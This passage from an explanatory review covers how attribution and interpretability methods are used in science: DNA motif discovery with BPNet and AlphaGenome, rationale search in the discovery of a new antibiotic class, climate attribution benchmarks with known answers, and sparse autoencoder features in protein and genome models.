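*Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* describes a motif for Oct4, a well-known stem-cell factor, that the models found but that failed further checks. The motif didn't appear reliably when the researchers trained the models on different parts of the data. It matched only 132 places in the genome, and measurements of Oct4 at those places showed poor evidence of binding. Many of the matches lay in the remains of ancient viruses, which exist in many near-identical copies. The researchers left the motif out of their analysis.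 None of these checks tested whether the attribution was faithful to the network, and it may well have been.

Another risk is that a network trained on one factor's binding highlights the motif of a partner that usually binds beside it. To reduce this risk, *JASPAR 2026*, the latest edition of a public reference collection of motifs, required support from in vitro experiments, which test what a factor binds outside the cell. Its curators trained a BPNet model on each of many human binding datasets and extracted motifs with DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. Motifs for 240 factors met the in vitro requirement. Attributions are now a routine source of reference data in this field, but only when combined with independent laboratory evidence.

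### AlphaGenome

Newer models cover much more DNA. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that takes a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements, including gene expression and chromatin accessibility. Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face* lists in silico mutagenesis among the software's built-in functions. Applying this method to the whole input would take three million evaluations, so researchers choose a short stretch around the site they are studying.

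In one example, AlphaGenome's developers applied the model to mutations found in a type of leukaemia. It predicted that the mutations activate a nearby gene, TAL1, which can drive the cancer. In silico mutagenesis of the mutated DNA showed that they do this by creating a motif for the transcription factor MYB. Biologists had already established this mechanism in the laboratory, so the example is a successful test of the model.

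Google DeepMind has also computed such effects in advance. Its AlphaGenome Atlas scores every possible single-letter change in the human genome, some nine billion changes across about three billion letters (Switzerland Omics, 2026). The overall score ranks changes by their predicted importance but doesn't explain them. A separate file gives the predicted effect on splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and rejoins the RNA copy of a gene. This at least narrows down the possible mechanism.

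These predictions are unusually easy to check because laboratories can make every single-letter variant of a short regulatory sequence and measure how strongly each one activates a test gene. This is the physical counterpart of in silico mutagenesis, and it shows whether a letter that affects the model's prediction also affects gene activity in a cell. But these experiments usually test the sequence outside its natural place in the genome, so they can miss effects that depend on distant DNA.

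### The search for a new class of antibiotics

Felix Wong and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that explanations of a neural network's predictions had helped them find a new structural class of antibiotics, a group of compounds that share a core. A class is more useful than a single compound because chemists can vary the rest of the molecule to make it safer or more potent.

They started by testing 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for whether they stopped *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether they harmed human cells. They then trained graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms connected by bonds, to predict both properties. Wong, Omori and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable deep learning platform for molecular discovery*, describe the method in detail and give the numbers at each stage:

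| Stage | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Tested to train the networks | 39,312, of which 512 were active |
| Scored by the networks | 12,076,365 |
| High predicted activity and low predicted toxicity | 3,646 |
| Of these, structurally new and without problematic parts | 1,261 |

To explain a high score, the researchers looked for a "rationale", a small, connected part of the molecule that scores highly by itself. It can contain no more than a set number of atoms, and it must score above a threshold when the network receives it as if it were a whole molecule.

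A molecule has too many possible parts to try them all, so the software uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also helped the program AlphaGo choose its moves. It starts with the whole molecule and repeatedly deletes a bond or a ring. At each step it picks the deletion with the highest value of

(W + c·R) / (1 + N).

Here R is the network's score for what is left after the deletion, N is the number of times the search has already tried this deletion, W is the sum of the final scores from those attempts, and the constant c sets the weight of R. With c = 1, a deletion with R = 0.3 and three earlier attempts whose final scores total 0.9 gets a value of (0.9 + 0.3)/4 = 0.3. A deletion with R = 0.6 and one earlier attempt with a final score of 0.2 gets (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4. The search therefore tries the second deletion next, despite the low final score of its only earlier attempt.

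Because the search is partly random, the rationales of similar molecules can differ by a few atoms. The researchers extracted the core that similar rationales share and treated it as a possible structural class. For some molecules, the search finds no rationale.

The researchers checked the rationales on antibiotics that chemists already understand. The rationale for amoxicillin overlapped with its β-lactam ring, and the rationale for cefmenoxime with its cephalosporin core, the parts known to give these drugs their activity. This overlap is encouraging, but these are the easiest cases, since such cores are common among known antibiotics and probably occurred in the training data.

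Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds against *S. aureus*, including 241 with high predicted activity and 30 with low. Compounds in the classes suggested by rationales were active more often. Two compounds from one class stood out. This class worked against strains resistant to the antibiotics methicillin and vancomycin, bacteria did not easily become resistant to it, and it reduced skin and thigh infections in mice.

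These experiments confirm that the compounds work, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation. A rationale is by construction sufficient for a high score, so it is faithful in that limited sense. However, the networks learned from whole molecules, and a fragment may be unlike anything in their training data. To show that a core causes the activity, chemists would compare close relatives of the compound with and without the core. Wong and colleagues describe such explanations as post hoc and leave open whether SHAP would have highlighted the same parts.

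The rationale also couldn't show how the drug kills bacteria, because the training data recorded only whether the bacteria grew. Investigating the mechanism took separate laboratory work. In Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, the difference in charge and acidity across the cell membrane that bacteria use for energy.

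The rationales helped the researchers choose which compounds to test. Wong and colleagues warn that more than half of the compounds predicted to be active are usually inactive. If several high-scoring compounds share a core, testing a few of them provides evidence about the whole group. The researchers then passed their findings to Phare Bio, a nonprofit, for more detailed study of the compounds' chemistry and possible clinical use. Success in mice is still an early result, since Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, put the usual failure rate at around 90% before the end of the first phase of clinical trials.

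### Climate benchmarks with known answers

Climate scientists use networks to find, for example, which parts of the ocean help predict rainfall on another continent. They can't experiment on the ocean, so they have to rely more on the attribution method. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) built an artificial climate in which the correct attributions are known.

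The inputs are a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 458 locations each. Every value is a deviation from the average for the season, and the researchers matched the correlations between locations to those in real observations. The quantity to predict is a sum of separate effects:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each function Cᵢ consists of straight-line pieces with randomly chosen slopes, and Cᵢ(0) = 0. If the baseline is the average temperature at each location, the true contribution of location i is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

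Suppose the effect at one location rises with a slope of 2 up to a deviation of 0.5 degrees and then falls with a slope of −1. At a deviation of 1 degree, the true contribution is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give 0.5 when applied to F itself. The gradient and the gradient times the input are both −1, so they have the wrong sign.

The researchers trained a network that explained over 99% of the variation in F on new maps. They then compared its attributions with the true contributions on 100,000 maps. Gradients and SmoothGrad had an average correlation of almost zero with the true contributions, as expected of methods that measure sensitivity rather than contribution. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the basic rule of LRP all reached about 0.8.

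Occlusion measures exactly how the network's output changes when one location is set to its average, and for F this change equals the true contribution. The gap between 0.8 and 1 must therefore come from differences between the network and F, even though their predictions are almost identical. A likely reason is that neighbouring parts of the sea have similar temperatures, so the network can give weight to the wrong neighbour and lose hardly any accuracy. A scientist who read a faithful heatmap of this network as a map of causes would be partly wrong.

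The benchmark also leaves out interactions between inputs, which are the hardest problem. F is a sum of separate effects, so no location's contribution depends on any other, and occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the same result. They give different results for the two-lamp network because the lamps interact, and parts of the real climate system interact too.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, built a second benchmark for convolutional networks. Each image contains circular and square frames, and the network has to decide which kind covers more pixels. It was right on just over 99% of the test images. Pixels in circles should count for "circles" and pixels in squares against it. The table compares the two benchmarks, using averages for the first and typical values from example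 images for the second:

| Method | Correlation with truth, sea temperatures | Correlation with truth, circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 | – | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, basic rule in the fully connected layers and αβ-rule in the convolutional ones | – | 0.8–0.9 |

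The αβ-rule did badly because it gave every frame the same sign, whether or not the frame supported the answer. It also marked the Atlantic as raising the output on a sea temperature map where the Atlantic lowered it. Mixing the two rules kept the signs correct and reduced the noise. However, the true map is flat inside each frame, which favors any method that produces smooth heatmaps. The network might also use the frames' edges to determine size, in which case a faithful heatmap would differ from the supposed true map.

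A change of units can make some of these explanations misleading. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the frames had the value 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the first layer to keep the network's predictions the same. Gradient times input, most LRP rules, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros then assigned no relevance to the inside of the frames. Climate scientists make the same kind of change when they switch from kelvins to degrees Celsius, or from temperatures to deviations from an average.

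Mamalakis and colleagues then applied the methods to a real task, counting atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) in simulated weather maps. The network chose the right one of three possible answers 62% of the time. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and the basic LRP rule gave heatmaps too noisy to interpret, which the researchers attribute to the network's greater depth. Experts had marked the rivers on the maps, but the researchers rightly refused to treat these marks as the correct heatmap, since the network may rely on winds elsewhere. On this task, they could use the benchmarks to explain why the methods disagreed, but not to determine which heatmap was right.

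In a later study from 2023, the same three researchers trained a network to estimate the level of global warming from a map of one year's temperatures. The attributions changed substantially with the baseline, and the researchers recommend choosing a baseline that fits the scientific question, such as why a year is warmer than the pre-industrial average. To test whether a region highlighted by the attributions causes the predicted effect, climate scientists can change that region in a physical simulation and see whether the effect follows.

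### Features inside protein and genome models

Attributions identify letters or positions in the input. Since 2024, researchers have also looked for biological knowledge in the internal units of large models trained on protein and DNA sequences, usually with sparse autoencoders. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that features from Evo 2, a DNA model, correlate with known elements such as exons, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps during splicing, and introns, the parts it removes.

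*RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts the shapes of proteins and answers questions about what they do. Replacing the model's internal record of a protein with an autoencoder's reconstruction lowered the F1 score of its answers only from 0.781 to 0.774 on 300 proteins, so the autoencoder's features retain nearly everything the model needs to answer. Only 13.7% of the features matched a known annotation, such as a protein family or a binding site, compared with 1.1% for an untrained autoencoder, so training produced most of the matches. Any new biology would be among the other 86%, but those features could also be mixtures of known things or have no biological meaning.

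*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 features from a protein model with six billion parameters, and GPT-5 had labelled all of them. The labels include 2,984 for sites that bind other molecules and 1,189 for catalytic functions. The two studies aren't directly comparable because their models and methods differ, but the gap between 13.7% and 100% is probably due more to the labelling than to the features. A language model can suggest a description for any feature, but each description still needs testing.

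Proteins related by evolution share their sequence, shape and function, so a model feature that seems to detect a shape may only be detecting a protein family. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) examines whether features of a small protein model correspond to local shapes, and keeps only one protein from each near-identical group so that one large family doesn't dominate the result. More distant relatives can still share both a sequence pattern and a shape.

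The evidence in these studies is mainly agreement with existing databases, which can confirm that a model has learned known biology but can't confirm a discovery. Protein engineering offers a more direct test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) uses features to predict protein function and design proteins when only a few laboratory measurements are available. If a feature represents an enzyme's stability, for example, strengthening that feature should lead to designs that are more stable when made in a laboratory. Success would show that the feature is useful for design, but explaining why the new enzyme is more stable would take further experiments.
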